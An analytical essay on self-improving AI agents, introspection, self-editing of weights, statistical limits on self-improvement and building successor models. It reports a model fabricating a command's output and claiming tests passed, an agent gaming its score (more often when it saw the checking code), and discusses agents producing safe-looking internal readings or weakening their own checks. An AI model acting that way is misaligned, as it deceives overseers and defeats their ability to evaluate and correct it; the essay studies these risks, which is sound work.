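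An agent can test edits to itself instead of understanding how it works, but it may need many tests. If one in 100 possible edits is an improvement, an agent that picks edits at random will need 100 tests on average to find one. If reading its logs raises its chance of picking a good edit to one in five, it will need only five on average. A rough description of itself can therefore be very useful to an agent, even if the description leaves out most of the details and anyone else could have written it.

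Zhang and colleagues noticed that when Claude was working with a very long record of its earlier work, it sometimes made up a command and its result without running anything. In one case it reported that all the tests had passed. The logs were a more reliable record of what the agent had done than its own account.

The researchers then ran 150 rounds in which agents earned points for removing this fault. The two most promising agents scored 1.67 and 2 out of 2. But one agent raised its score without fixing the underlying problem. The researchers found that this happened more often when agents could see the code that checked them, which seems to have made it easier to cheat.

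One response is to let the test improve along with the agents. The Red Queen Gödel Machine of 2026 does this in stages, evolving the evaluators as well as the agents. This comes closer to the deepest level in Koch's scheme, where the standard itself changes. Koch points out that a new standard has to be judged by some other standard. If we use the old one, it remains the final standard, and if we use a third, we would have to explain where it came from. A person who expects parenthood to change her values has the same difficulty, since she has to decide whether to have a child using the values she has now.

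### Reading one's own weights

An agent could also study its weights with the tools of interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the parts of a network do. The researchers who found Gemma's gates could have written their calculations and experiments as a program. Given that program, a copy of its own weights and enough computing time, Gemma could in principle find the gates too. If it also had permission to change the weights it runs on, it could then remove one.

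Gemma would be learning about itself as an outside scientist does, without privileged access. But what it learned could be more accurate than an unaided self-report, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it adds. Studying a system from the outside is currently the better way to learn about its process and implementation, and it would work just as well when a system studies itself.

Reading its own weights or activations with a tool is usually slower for a model than introspection. The delay matters little for weights, which change slowly or not at all, but it matters more for activations, which change with every token. If a tool were fast enough for a model to read its activations and act on them while answering, this might count as introspection under Kammerer and Frankish's definition.

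If an agent studying itself mistakenly changes the part of itself that weighs evidence, it may be unable to see the mistake afterwards, like the users of Mandik's sliders. An outside scientist avoids this problem. An agent could also avoid it by changing a copy and letting the unchanged original judge the result, although the original's own mistakes would still affect the judgment.

Self-editing could also put other people at risk. An agent that could trace its errors to particular weights and correct them might come to understand itself better than its supervisors understand it. If developers rewarded it for internal readings that looked safe, it could learn to produce such readings without changing its behaviour, and editing access would make this easier. The counterargument is that supervisors can't oversee a system nobody understands, so some tools of this kind are necessary. Both points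 seem logically right to me, but they favour different arrangements. Supervisors can use tools for reading a network without letting the network edit itself. The finding that agents cheated more when they could see the checking code is a small piece of evidence for keeping reading tools separate from editing access.

### Whether lasting improvement needs self-knowledge

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that an agent will not keep improving for long unless it can manage its own learning, which requires assessing its abilities, planning what to learn and how, and judging whether the plan worked. An athlete taking up a new sport does this when she recognises that she has stamina but poor agility, chooses exercises accordingly, and looks for a coach when practising alone stops helping.

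In most present systems, people have made these decisions in advance. Liu and van der Schaar expect such fixed arrangements to fail when the agent meets new kinds of task or becomes too capable for the method. For example, an agent may become better at producing answers than at checking them, so that a training loop based on its own checks stops working. Their best example of a more independent learner is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It tracks its skills and chooses what to try next, and it did better than a version that followed an expert's curriculum. But the way it learns each skill never changes, and Liu and van der Schaar found few systems, if any, that revise how they learn.

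They accept that their claim needs more systematic testing. SEAL's puzzle experiment partly supports it, because the model's results improved greatly when it learned to choose its own training settings, although one fixed choice made by people did better still. The self-knowledge they mean is knowledge of abilities and strategies. An athlete doesn't need to know about her synapses, and their argument doesn't imply that an agent needs to know its weights.

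Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang and colleagues, who used Kleene's theorem to construct a self-editing program, suggest that self-improvement has a similar threshold. In their view, a system can improve itself completely and without outside help only if it can recover an adequate description of its own workings, simulate them and change them. They judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection" and remain below the threshold. They base this judgment on how the models are built, not on the theorem alone.

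One survey of the evidence shows that many attempts at self-improvement stall. Models that criticise and revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, they often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Training on their own output can also cause model collapse, in which each generation of a model loses some of the variety of the last. For example, if a word makes up one in every 1,000 words that a model writes, a sample of 1,000 words has about a 37% chance of not containing it. A new model trained only on that sample would not learn the word.

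These failures may come from a lack of outside feedback more than a lack of introspection. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which had outside tests to learn from, kept improving for 80 rounds without access to its model's weights. SEAL trained on its own writing, but the passages and questions came from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that model collapse would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. Natural selection also produced more complex animals from simpler ones without any of the animals understanding how they worked. The failures so far don't show that a system with no outside test would need to simulate itself to improve, though it might well need to.

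### When a change makes later learning worse

A system that understood every change it made to itself could still damage its ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves a result about agents that can enlarge the range of rules they are able to learn. In its example, an agent separates points on a line into two groups using a polynomial whose degree it can keep raising. A polynomial of degree 9 can sort any ten points into any two groups, so the agent would fit ten points perfectly even if they had been assigned to groups by coin toss. It would then be right about half the time on new points assigned the same way, so it could not use its perfect score on the first ten to judge how well it had learned.

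The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can sort in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues consider the collection of all rules that an agent could reach by modifying itself. They prove that the agent is guaranteed to be able to learn, whatever the source of its data, if and only if this collection has a finite VC dimension. If each change can raise the degree and the agent always prefers more flexibility, the VC dimension is infinite and the guarantee disappears, even though every step looked like an improvement.

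They propose two checks on any change. The new version must stay within a family of rules whose VC dimension is at most K, fixed before the test. And its error on separate test data must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is the smallest improvement worth having and ε allows for luck. Leaving out a constant factor,

ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

where n is the number of test examples and δ the accepted chance of being misled. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and K = 10, ε is about 3.6 percentage points, so the error has to fall by more than 7 points. With K = 1,000 it would have to fall by more than 63 points, which is usually impossible. The more an agent is free to become, the more evidence it needs that a change has helped.

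An agent that loses the theorem's guarantee may still learn. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to fit random labels, yet they often learn well from real data. The proof that an agent would go past every limit also assumes that it values flexibility for its own sake. Still, the score of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent fell from 38% to 30.7% on the full test, which shows on a small scale how choosing changes based on limited evidence can inflate results.

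Complete self-knowledge would not supply the missing evidence or protect the two checks. If the agent can edit the checks, it needs a safeguard against weakening them, and that safeguard needs protection too. Wang and colleagues say that the checks could be fixed or enforced from outside, or that every change to them could be required to pass a similar check, but they do not claim to have solved the problem. As with Löb's theorem, an agent cannot establish that its future judgments will be sound just by reading all of its own code.

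### Building a successor

Zhang and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other large laboratories are investing heavily in AI systems that improve their own prompts, tools, memory and even weights. A model that designs and trains the next model does not change its own weights. It builds a successor, though people often describe AI systems that help with AI research as improving themselves.

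It is not always clear whether an agent has changed itself or made a new agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each changed agent is a new program, and its parent stays in the archive unaltered, so the agent has improved itself only if we count the whole line of agents as one system. Koch asks what would have to stay the same for this to be reasonable once a system can change its rules, its ways of changing them and its standards. The answer may not matter to a company that wants better software, but it matters for self-knowledge, because a parent that knows its offspring's code knows about another program, even if the two are nearly identical.

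Building a successor also doesn't require knowing how it will work internally. An engineer can choose the data, start the optimizer and measure the results without learning what any of the new network's weights do, and an AI system that took over the engineer's job could do the same.
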